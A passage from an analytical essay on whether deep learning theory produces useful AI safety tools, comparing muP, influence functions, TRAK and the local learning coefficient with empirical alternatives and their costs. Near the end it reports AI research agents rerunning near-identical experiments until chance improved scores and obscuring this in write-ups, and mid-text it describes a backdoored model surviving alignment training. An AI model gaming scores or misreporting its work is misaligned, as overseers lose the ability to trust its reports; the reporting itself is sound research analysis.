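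In Llama-type language models, this was true only at the start of training. The ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width Kosson and colleagues tested. Batch size helps explain why. A step changes the network's response to a token partly through that token's own gradient, which lines up with the signals as muP assumes, and partly through the gradients of all the other tokens in the batch. In a simplified calculation with random data, the other tokens' combined effect is larger than the token's own by a factor of about √(batch size/width). Kosson and colleagues used batches of about a million tokens, so for a width of 2,048 that factor is about 23.

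Learning rates nevertheless transferred well, because of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With Adam, the size of each update relative to the weights eventually settles in proportion to

√(learning rate × weight decay).

For a network 16 times as wide, muP divides the learning rate by 16. If the weight decay stays the same, the relative updates are four times smaller, which is too small when the ratio is 1 at both widths. If the researcher also multiplies the weight decay by 16, the product of the two stays the same, and so do the relative updates. In tests with models of up to a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, the best learning rate transferred well when the weight decay was increased this way and poorly when it was left unchanged.

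Weight decay therefore undoes muP's correction for most of training, leaving only a period of smaller steps at the beginning. Kosson and colleagues could sometimes get the same benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites research that found muP transfer works mainly early in training unless engineers adjust the weight decay. *Tensor Programs V* had listed weight decay among the settings that do not transfer.

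The theory gave a useful rule but wrongly explained why it works in long training runs. Similarly, in the experiment with "almost equal" strings of brackets, the models shifted towards nesting as predicted, but not by the predicted mechanism. In both cases, researchers found the problem only because they measured the intermediate step as well as the outcome. This would matter for a safety tool, because a rule that works for an unknown reason may stop working when someone changes the batch size, the optimizer or the length of training.

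### Where theory cannot yet guide an experiment

Theory gives researchers reason to expect a scaling law to be a straight line on a log-log plot, but it still can't predict the exponent, which sets the line's slope. They have to measure the slope by training a series of small models, and they may have to do it again if they change the data substantially.

Most results also concern a single stage of training that starts from random weights. Developers of frontier models pretrain them, fine-tune them and then apply reinforcement learning, so the later stages start from trained weights. In the linear network above, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned at t = 3.45 if u starts at 0.001, but at t = 0 if an earlier stage has already raised u to 0.5. To predict the timing in fine-tuning, a researcher would need to know the starting value of u for every relevant pattern, and nobody knows how to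 list those patterns in a language model.

Tuning also gets harder. *Tensor Programs V* warns that muP may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets, where the main problem is often overfitting, which depends on the amount of data as well as model size. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models to see how easily an attacker could restore the medical knowledge, they searched again for the best learning rate at each model size. The best rates ranged from 0.0003 to 0.001 and showed no clear trend.

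Fine-tuning may be easier to analyse than pretraining in one respect. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to a linear approximation of themselves during fine-tuning, the case that neural tangent kernel theory describes best. If that holds for the fine-tuning that shapes a model's values, theorists could use existing mathematics to predict some of its effects.

A later training stage can also undo much of what an earlier one taught. Souly and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor, trained it to follow instructions and then gave it a simulated round of alignment training. About 50 to 100 alignment examples greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Even a perfect prediction of what the model had learned before alignment training would have been a poor guide to how it behaved afterwards.

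Reinforcement learning is the least understood of the three stages. Simon and colleagues list it among the settings where theorists still hope to apply solvable models. The model learns from responses it has written itself, whereas nearly all the theory described here assumes a dataset fixed before training.

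## Which tools came from deep learning theory

muP is the clearest case of a useful rule that researchers derived from a theory of how networks learn. Most of the other tools have a more mixed ancestry. This matters for the argument from by-products, because a tool that came from somewhere else is no evidence that the search for a theory pays.

The table sorts the tools into those that came from deep learning theory, those whose mathematics came from another field, and those based on measurements that theory explained later.

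| Tool or finding | Origin | Group |
|---|---|---|
| muP | Analysis of infinitely wide networks | Theory was the source |
| Local learning coefficient | Singular learning theory | Theory was the source |
| Susceptibilities | Singular learning theory and statistical physics | Theory was the source, in part |
| Influence functions | Robust statistics | Borrowed |
| TRAK | Statistics, with the neural tangent kernel as motivation | Mostly borrowed |
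| Bayesian influence function | Bayesian statistics, with a local posterior from work on the LLC | Mostly borrowed |
| Scaling laws | Measurement | Theory came afterwards |
| Edge of stability | Measurement | Theory came afterwards |

### Borrowed mathematics

Influence functions are decades older than their use on neural networks. The statistician Dennis Cook published on them in 1977, and his work with Sanford Weisberg in the early 1980s contains the formula that Koh and Liang later applied. Influence functions belong to robust statistics, which studies how far a few unusual data points can distort an estimate. Before Koh and Liang, machine learning researchers had made little use of them, partly because they require second derivatives.

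Advances in computation removed that obstacle. A 1994 algorithm multiplies the Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute one gradient, without writing out the Hessian. A 2016 optimisation method uses these products to estimate the Hessian's inverse, but only for simple models. Koh and Liang combined the two so that the method would run on neural networks, and they did not need a theory of how networks learn to do so. Theory contributed later, when Bae and colleagues worked out what the scores measure.

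TRAK is harder to classify. Simon and colleagues credit it to neural tangent kernel theory, but its leave-one-out formula for logistic regression dates from 1981, and the lemma behind its random projections from 1984. The kernel theory added a reason to expect that a linear approximation of a network would be accurate. However, that theory approximates the network around its initial weights, while TRAK does so around the trained ones. Park and colleagues also note that influence functions lead to the same single-model formula, so it can be derived without the kernel. The step that sets small scores to zero relies on a finding from experiments with datamodels, the method based on retraining.

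Kreer and colleagues credit the Bayesian influence function to work on Bayesian robustness and to a standard result in statistical physics that relates a system's random fluctuations to its response to a small disturbance. The sampler, SGLD, came from Bayesian machine learning in 2011. Singular learning theory contributed the local posterior, but even the term that keeps it local is another form of the damping used in influence functions. Kreer and colleagues present the local version as new, but a statistician could have combined these pieces without singular learning theory.

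### What singular learning theory supplied

The case for a theoretical origin is strongest for the local learning coefficient. Someone measuring a trained network's complexity might have looked at its curvature or counted its active neurons. They would have had little reason to estimate the exponent at which a volume shrinks unless a theorem connected that exponent to learning.

However, Watanabe had published his theory in a book by 2009, and Lau and colleagues published their estimator in 2023, so safety researchers were adapting mathematics that already existed. That supports paying people to search old theory for usable parts, which risks less than paying them to build a new theory. A tool's origin in theory also doesn't show that the theory was necessary. When Ji and colleagues sampled Pythia-1B carefully, their estimates almost duplicated a plain sum of curvatures, which an experimenter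 could have measured without the theory.

Susceptibilities take their name from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field. The covariance formula also comes from physics. Singular learning theory influenced what Baker and colleagues measure in each attention head, which is a quantity modeled on the refined LLC.

### Measured first, explained later

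Researchers found scaling laws by training many models and plotting the losses. Simon and colleagues list several explanations that theorists have since proposed, including the number of dimensions the data effectively occupies and power laws within the tasks themselves, but none has settled why the laws hold.

The edge of stability has a similar history, but theory contributed to the discovery. An early sign appeared in 2018, a systematic study followed in 2021, and a general quantitative account of why the curvature stops rising came in 2022. The level at which it stops, about 2/η for learning rate η, was already known from the basic analysis of gradient descent on a quadratic function. Without that value for comparison, an experimenter would have seen the curvature level off at a different height for each learning rate and might not have recognised a single law.

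Simon and colleagues call the explanation of such findings "top-down" theory and point out that Kepler, Boyle and Ohm also found their laws by observation. That is a fair description of how sciences grow, but these two discoveries still came mainly from measurement.

### Where muP came from

In the 1990s Radford Neal showed that a random network with one infinitely wide hidden layer behaves like a Gaussian process, a standard object in statistics. Around 2016 researchers at Google Brain and their collaborators studied how signals pass through deep random networks. At infinite width, the inputs to each neuron follow a bell curve, so the researchers could use a simple formula to calculate each layer's statistics from those of the layer before. Their work described networks before training. In 2018 several groups described the training of infinitely wide two-layer networks whose internal features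 develop during training. For a few years nobody was sure how to extend this to deeper networks.

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) combined these lines of work. It described each way of setting up a network by how three things scale with width: a fixed multiplier on each layer's weights, the size of the starting weights, and the learning rate. If the learning rate is too high for the width, the network's signals grow without bound, and if it is too low, the network's function never changes. Yang and Hu proved that, at infinite width, every choice between these extremes either lets features develop during training or keeps them fixed, as in neural tangent kernel theory.

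The standard setup has fixed features because its learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/width to prevent a blow-up. muP is the setup that lets every layer change as much as possible without a blow-up. Yang and Hu write that their paper was the original motivation for the Tensor Programs series, although three papers building the mathematics came first. muP was therefore more a goal of the theory than an accidental by-product.

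### Could a toy model have been enough?

In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC argued that researchers could have reached muP by experiment, or by rough calculation with a simple toy model. *Tensor Programs V* contains such a model. It is a network with one input, one output, n hidden neurons and no nonlinear steps. If U is the list of weights into the hidden neurons and V the list of weights out of them, the output for an input of 1 is the dot product V · U. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ depends on the error. The new output is

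V · U + θ(U · U) + θ(V · V) + θ²(U · V).

Under standard settings, the entries of U start at about size 1, so U · U is about n. With θ = 0.1, one step moves the output by about 10 at width 100 and by about 1,000 at width 10,000. muP for plain gradient descent starts the entries of V at about size 1/n, divides V's learning rate by n and multiplies U's by n. Each of the two middle terms is then about θ, so one step moves the output by about 0.2 at either width.

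The toy derivation takes a few lines of algebra and no random matrix theory, so LawrenceC is right that people can justify the main idea of muP without the heavy mathematics. It is weaker evidence that they would have discovered muP that way, because the same author produced both the theory and the toy derivation, as LawrenceC noted, and an argument is much easier to simplify when you already know its conclusion.

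The toy model does not single out muP either, so someone working only from it could have settled on the wrong rule. *Tensor Programs V* mentions in a footnote that an older recipe, Glorot initialization, also keeps this small network stable. But once the network includes certain normalisation layers, which are common in language models, Glorot initialization lets the output blow up, while muP does not.

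Engineers had also been doing calculations of this kind for years. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* cites the popular recipes for starting weights, which came from rough estimates of how signals grow from layer to layer. Those estimates covered the network before training. Extending them to the first update looks like a small step now, but the earliest recipe Simon and colleagues mention dates from 1998, and muP from 2020. Part of the delay may simply be because very wide networks were rare for most of that time.

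### What the experimental route produced

About 18 months before muP, Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019) ran a large experiment on how the best settings change with width, reported in *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*. They trained three families of image classifiers at many widths, with 20 random starts for each setting. (This Park is not the one who developed TRAK.) In networks without batch normalisation, a common stabilising step, the best ratio of learning rate to batch size stayed the same as a standard network got wider.

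That rule limits wide networks to small batches, because the highest stable learning rate falls in proportion to 1/width. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best ratio of learning rate to batch size is 0.1 to 64 and the highest stable rate is 0.4 at the base width. At eight times that width, the highest stable rate is 0.05, so the largest batch is 32 examples. At 256 times the base width, the largest batch is a single example, and the rule cannot be applied to wider networks. Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues noted this limit themselves. Their search used one learning rate for the whole network, so it could not have found muP's separate rules for different layers.

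This is some evidence that muP was hard to find by experiment, but it comes from only one study, which had a different aim. The study looked for the best test accuracy on images after long training, while *Tensor Programs V* looked mainly at training loss. The study also drew on theory. Most of its runs used a setup from neural tangent kernel research because it allowed one learning rate to work at every width.

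Practitioners had already found at least one part of muP. *Tensor Programs V* reports that fairseq, a widely used library for training language models, already scaled its input layer as the original version of muP prescribes. Practitioners might have found more, since getting the learning rate right saves money for anyone who trains large models. But the rules for different layers have to change together, so a search that adjusts one setting at a time can miss the right combination.

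Simon and colleagues credit both Geiger and co-workers (2020) and Yang and Hu with extending the two-layer result to networks of any depth. The two groups did this at nearly the same time, so muP probably did not depend on one brilliant person. But both were studying infinitely wide networks, so the coincidence is little evidence about whether engineers would have found muP without theory.

The theory was not enough by itself. Yang and Hu covered only plain gradient descent, and *Tensor Programs V* extended the theory to Adam. That paper supported transfer across depth, batch size and length of training only with experiments. It also calls it a puzzle that the best learning rate settles down at modest widths while the network's performance keeps improving. If performance stopped improving at the same width, there would be no reason to train the larger model.

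### The case of superposition

LawrenceC's other example is the toy models of superposition. They led to sparse autoencoders, which he says a leading lab uses in production. He adds that a more mathematical line of research on how networks compute with superposed concepts did not produce the useful part.

The example is a good reason not to judge theory by its difficulty, but it gives little reason to reject theory itself, because a small model built to explain a general feature of networks is theory. Simon and colleagues list solvable toy models first among their evidence, and they advise newcomers that a simple, useful idea is generally worth more than a difficult theorem. They and LawrenceC disagree here largely about which theorists to support. For a funder, the work on superposition suggests backing people who build small models and test them quickly, though muP shows that several years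 of heavier mathematics can also produce something engineers use.

### What history can and cannot settle

The order of events can rule out some claims about where a tool came from. For example, scaling laws can't have come from theory if nobody had derived them when researchers plotted the curves. A history can also show that a particular route was sufficient, as the infinite-width route was for muP, but not that it was necessary, because we can't observe what would have happened without the theorists' work.

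There are also few groups in deep learning that worked on the same problem without knowing any of the theory. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, for example, worked on both the 2016 research on signals in deep networks and the 2019 search over widths. Because theorists and experimenters are often the same people, an experiment's success or failure does not show what experimenters would have achieved without theory.

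A list of successful tools is also a biased sample. It leaves out theories that produced nothing usable and experiments that found no pattern, so it cannot show how often either kind of work produces a useful tool.

Forty years passed between Cook's paper and Koh and Liang's, and 14 between Watanabe's book and the LLC estimator. In both cases the mathematics was available long before anyone turned it into a tool for modern networks. Faster computers and larger models explain part of the wait, but a funder can also infer that few people both knew the old mathematics and had a new problem that it fitted.

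## What the same results cost by empirical means

A tool's value today depends on what people could use in its place, even if nobody can say who would have invented it without theory. If a keyword search or a plain retraining experiment gives an equally good answer with fewer resources, safety research would lose very little without the tool. The best alternative differs from task to task, and it does not always outperform the tool.

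### Retraining thousands of models

Datamodels are a brute-force alternative to influence functions. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and recorded how strongly each one favoured the right answer for a given test image. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts this number from which training images were included. For example, if training on images A and B gives an output of 5, A and C gives 4, and B and C gives 1, then the fitted weights are 4 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With 50,000 training images, the fit needs far more than three models, and the researchers also pushed most of the weights to zero.

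The method uses no gradients or Hessian and assumes only that the effects of training examples roughly add up. On new random halves of the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual average outputs was above 0.99. The predictions also held for deliberate deletions. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4% of the data) made the classifier wrong.

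This meant training 300,000 classifiers at 17 seconds each, or about 1,400 GPU-hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI systems do research, prices an hour on a newer chip at $2.50. At that price, the set would cost about $3,500. The classifiers served 60,000 different queries, so training time averaged about 85 seconds per query.

Retraining a large language model many times is prohibitively expensive. Training 100 models on random halves of the data takes as much computation as 50 full pretraining runs, so if one run costs $1 million, the experiment costs $50 million. An accurate fit may take far more models, tens or even hundreds of thousands according to Park and colleagues. To show that TRAK matches datamodels, they had to use models small enough to retrain many times.

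### Classifiers, similarity search and language-model judges

Other rivals do scale. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and tested how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first. In a harder version, the ordinary data included safe responses to unsafe requests, such as refusals. These look like the unsafe examples but teach the opposite lesson. The table gives the AUPRC, where random ranking would score about 0.01 or less. The last four methods used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

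| Method | Without safe lookalikes | With safe lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Similarity of internal activity | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Gradient similarity (direction only) | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |

WildGuard did best on both versions, and its performance barely dropped on the lookalikes, which the attribution methods often flagged as unsafe. But its developers had trained it for this kind of task, and the comparison leaves out the resources that training required. One of the three sources of unsafe examples also came from WildGuard's developers. A classifier is still the better choice for openly harmful text. When all the examples were bad advice, however, EK-FAC's ranking was more useful than WildGuard's.

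Keyword search does well when the source shares distinctive words with the query. Jiao and colleagues removed that advantage by changing names in the training texts, for instance from Microsoft to Google. BM25, a keyword search method, then found only 24% to 31% of the sources in its top 50 results, compared with 49% to 63% for gradient similarity. For the largest model (8 billion parameters), simply comparing internal activity did as well as comparing gradients.

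A language-model judge is the strongest alternative when the harm is visible in the text, as it was for risky financial advice. For Tulu 3, whose examples looked harmless, the gradient method reduced successful attacks more than an 8-billion-parameter judge did, and it probably needed less computation. Running text through the judge takes about 13 times as much computation as running it through the 600-million-parameter model that supplied the gradients. Computing a full gradient roughly triples the smaller model's computation, but the judge still needs more than four times as much.

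Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, performed best on Tulu 3 and also beat EK-FAC in both columns of the table. Correcting for curvature did help Sindlinger and colleagues trace grammar, so it is sometimes worthwhile. But much of the benefit of attribution comes from comparing gradients, which requires very little theory. Probes are even faster, and Kowal and colleagues recommend gradients mainly when the training data and the unwanted behaviour are about very different subjects.

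### Watching a model develop

The loss curve is the easiest alternative to the local learning coefficient (LLC) to obtain, because training produces it anyway, but it is also the least informative. Murfet's group found several stages in the training of a small transformer that hardly showed in its loss.

Researchers learn more from behavioural tests at checkpoints. Sindlinger and colleagues used at most 1,000 sentence pairs for each grammar pattern, so testing one checkpoint on one pattern means running at most 2,000 short sentences through the model. An LLC estimate needs a whole run of sampling steps, each of which takes about as much compute as a training step. Susceptibilities cost far more. Baker and colleagues reported a cost of $5,000 for one checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, and at that rate measuring all 154 public checkpoints would cost $770,000.

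When researchers can already name an ability, a behavioural test is more direct and takes less work than measuring the LLC. The argument for using the LLC depends on its ability to detect changes that nobody has thought to test for.

Simple curvature is a closer alternative to the LLC because neither requires researchers to name an ability. Researchers can estimate the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues without tuning a sampler, using Hessian-vector products that each take about as long to compute as a gradient. Curvature tracked the LLC closely during grokking and in Pythia-1B. The two differed after grokking, but nobody has yet used that difference to produce a better warning.

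The refined LLC's best result was identifying an attention head that specialised in code. A plain experiment could probably have found it too. The network had only 16 heads, so researchers could have disabled each one in turn and measured how much worse the network did on several kinds of text. This method needs no sampling, although the number of combinations of heads to test grows quickly in a larger model.

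### The costs that comparisons leave out

Timings usually cover only calculating the scores. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours to check three influence methods on small models, with a single training run for each condition. Repeating the reported experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours, and the other 1,000 included failed runs and resubmissions. Yu and colleagues spent about 2,400 GPU-hours on their main comparison of attribution methods.

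The empirical alternatives also need validation. Developers have to delete the top documents from a keyword ranking or a judge's ratings and retrain to find out whether removing them changes the model. But a person can look at a judge's choices and see roughly why it made them, while the examples that influence functions pick out often have no obvious feature in common. Developers therefore have more reason to pay for retraining before they trust an influence score.

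At $2.50 an hour, Sindlinger and colleagues' computing would cost about $4,300. Jaffe and Sherburn value an expert's time at $119 an hour, so the same money would pay for 36 hours of one researcher's work. If each of the paper's four authors had spent 500 hours on it, their time would have cost $238,000, about 55 times as much as the computing. The 500 hours are a guess, but labour would still have cost more than computing at 50 hours each. For experiments on small models, a method that saves GPU-hours but takes specialists months to get working does not save money overall.

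Without its conditional part, the grant to Resolution, the group that leaders of Timaeus helped to found, is $108 million. That would pay for about 450 empirical studies at $242,000 each, or about 450 researchers for a year at $119 an hour. The grant also has to pay for other kinds of theory and for computing, so it is not the price of the LLC or any other single tool. A funder can still ask whether the theory will teach safety researchers more than several hundred retraining studies would. There may not be enough good ideas or qualified people for that many studies, which would make the alternative less valuable.

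The effect of delay is harder to quantify. Nearly three years passed between Timaeus's public launch and the first use of patterning on a 9-billion-parameter model. Researchers had probes for finding data that pushes models towards bad traits in the same year that emergent misalignment was discovered. This comparison is somewhat unfair to patterning, because the probes drew on years of earlier interpretability work. But a developer with a faulty model needs a fix in weeks, and a tool that arrives three years later can only help with later models.

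### Whether explanations change what people do

Theorists can reasonably reply that an empirical method that works now may fail later, and that theory can explain why it works and where it will stop working. For example, Kowal and colleagues' derivation gives a reason to expect probes to fail when the training data and the unwanted behaviour are about different subjects, as they sometimes did with the maths mistakes.

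The measurements partly support the derivation, since the probe scores generally agreed more with Concept Influence, the method they approximate, than with ordinary influence functions. However, the projection difference was in use before anyone derived it this way, and the experiments alone would have led to the same advice about when to use gradients. To show that the explanation adds something, researchers could measure how well changes carry over on a new dataset, use that to predict whether the probe will fail, and only then retrain.

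Yu and colleagues provide a clearer case in which an explanation changed a method. They wanted to know why gradient methods missed documents that plainly stated a fact. Let p be the probability that the model gives a token. The usual loss is −log p, and the alternative they tried, the negative log-odds, is −log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients point the same way, but

usual gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient.

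If the model has learned a fact and gives its key token a probability of 0.99, the usual loss shrinks that token's gradient to 1%, while an unimportant word with a probability of 0.2 keeps 80% of its gradient. The tokens that carry the fact can therefore contribute least to the gradient because the model has already learned them.

Switching to the log-odds moved one relevant document from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th. The researchers then tested the change by retraining on a separate set of facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8% with the original loss and by 40% with the new one. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% when they also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

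This is a real but modest success for explanation. The formula takes one line of calculus, and the researchers found the problem by looking at scores for individual tokens, without needing a theory of what networks learn. More awkwardly for theorists, TRAK already used the log-odds but then multiplied by a factor from the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, which brought its gradients back towards the usual loss. The method traced facts better without that factor.

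Other explanations have changed practice too. Bae and colleagues' account of influence functions gave researchers a way to check their calculations with less compute than full retraining, and Kosson and colleagues' account of muP gives engineers a reason to adjust weight decay along with the learning rate. Both explanations were local, and in both cases experiments on trained networks showed that the earlier account was wrong.

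### Benefits for more capable models

Developers can use the same tools to make models stronger, which complicates the case for funding them as safety research. Attribution can pick training data that improves a model's abilities. Jiao and colleagues tested this by training a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model for 200 more steps on data that each method had selected. The table gives the average over seven benchmarks for the later of two starting checkpoints, and the estimated computation relative to random selection:

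| Selection method | Average score | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.83 | 1× |
| BM25 | 50.26 | 1× |
| Gradient similarity | 50.26 | 11× |
| Classifier for educational value | 50.63 | 1.07× |

The classifier got the best score with almost no extra computation. In fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model, LESS took 11 times the computation of random selection and scored slightly below the average of three random selections on all three target tests. So attribution has not yet given developers much that simpler tools could not, at least in these short training runs. muP has given them more, by reducing the computation needed for hyperparameter tuning.

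A safety funder has two reasons to put less value on a tool that makes models more capable. Companies would probably have paid for it themselves, so the funder's money adds less. The tool may also speed up AI development, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks safety work needs more time. Both reasons apply strongly to muP. They apply less to susceptibilities and the LLC, which have less obvious commercial value so far, but those tools also have the weakest evidence of usefulness. Experimental work has the same problem, as the success of the educational classifier shows.

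### When AI systems do the research

AI systems are changing the cost of both kinds of work. In TasteVal, a model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate, fixed coding agent runs them on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same agent and the same limit of 40 GPU-hours, and used the best human attempt on each of eight tasks as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 matched those scores with less computation, by an estimated factor of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

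The result favours experiment, particularly for problems where a computer can score the outcome quickly. Choosing among attribution methods is one such problem, because each candidate gets a retraining score or an AUPRC. A team could let a model try hundreds of variants without knowing why any of them works.

But cheap labour also makes computation a larger share of the total cost. Forty GPU-hours cost $100, about 1% of the cost of a run by an expert but about a third of the cost of a run by the model. Once people's time is no longer the main expense, avoiding thousands of retrainings becomes relatively more valuable, which favours TRAK and muP.

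Jaffe and Sherburn also asked language models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the results of earlier ones. The models' accuracy was about halfway between that of guessing that the last score will repeat and the best that random noise allows. This offers an alternative to predictive theory, though only for benchmark scores. A developer who wants to know the result of a training run may not care whether the forecast comes from equations or a language model.

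In the same study, however, none of 540 final submissions by models contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so the tasks may not have required one. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Many safety questions also lack an agreed scoring method, including how to measure hidden deception.

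Inventing a new method is harder for AI systems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI describe giving two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to find a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, without seeing the paper. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by reworking older ideas, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance. Their write-ups obscured this, and people had to check every result.

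Owen and Bye's findings are a reason to keep funding people who come up with new methods, whether they are theorists or experimenters. They also mean that automated experiments take extra work, because someone has to catch misleading reports. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise distinguishes open-ended research from tasks on which success is easy to verify. Models also can't yet replace people in choosing safety projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better of two safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves and 50% for guessing.

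One advantage of theory is that a computer can check a formal proof without trusting whoever wrote it. AI systems have become very good at proving precisely stated theorems. Yu and colleagues used a language model for the proofs in their paper, then checked them by hand. Some of the gaps in singular learning theory are precise enough for this approach, including Lau and colleagues' conjecture that a pull towards the trained weights can replace the small ball in the definition of the LLC. An AI system might prove it for very little money. Researchers would still need experiments to tell whether their sampler gives accurate estimates in a network with a billion weights.
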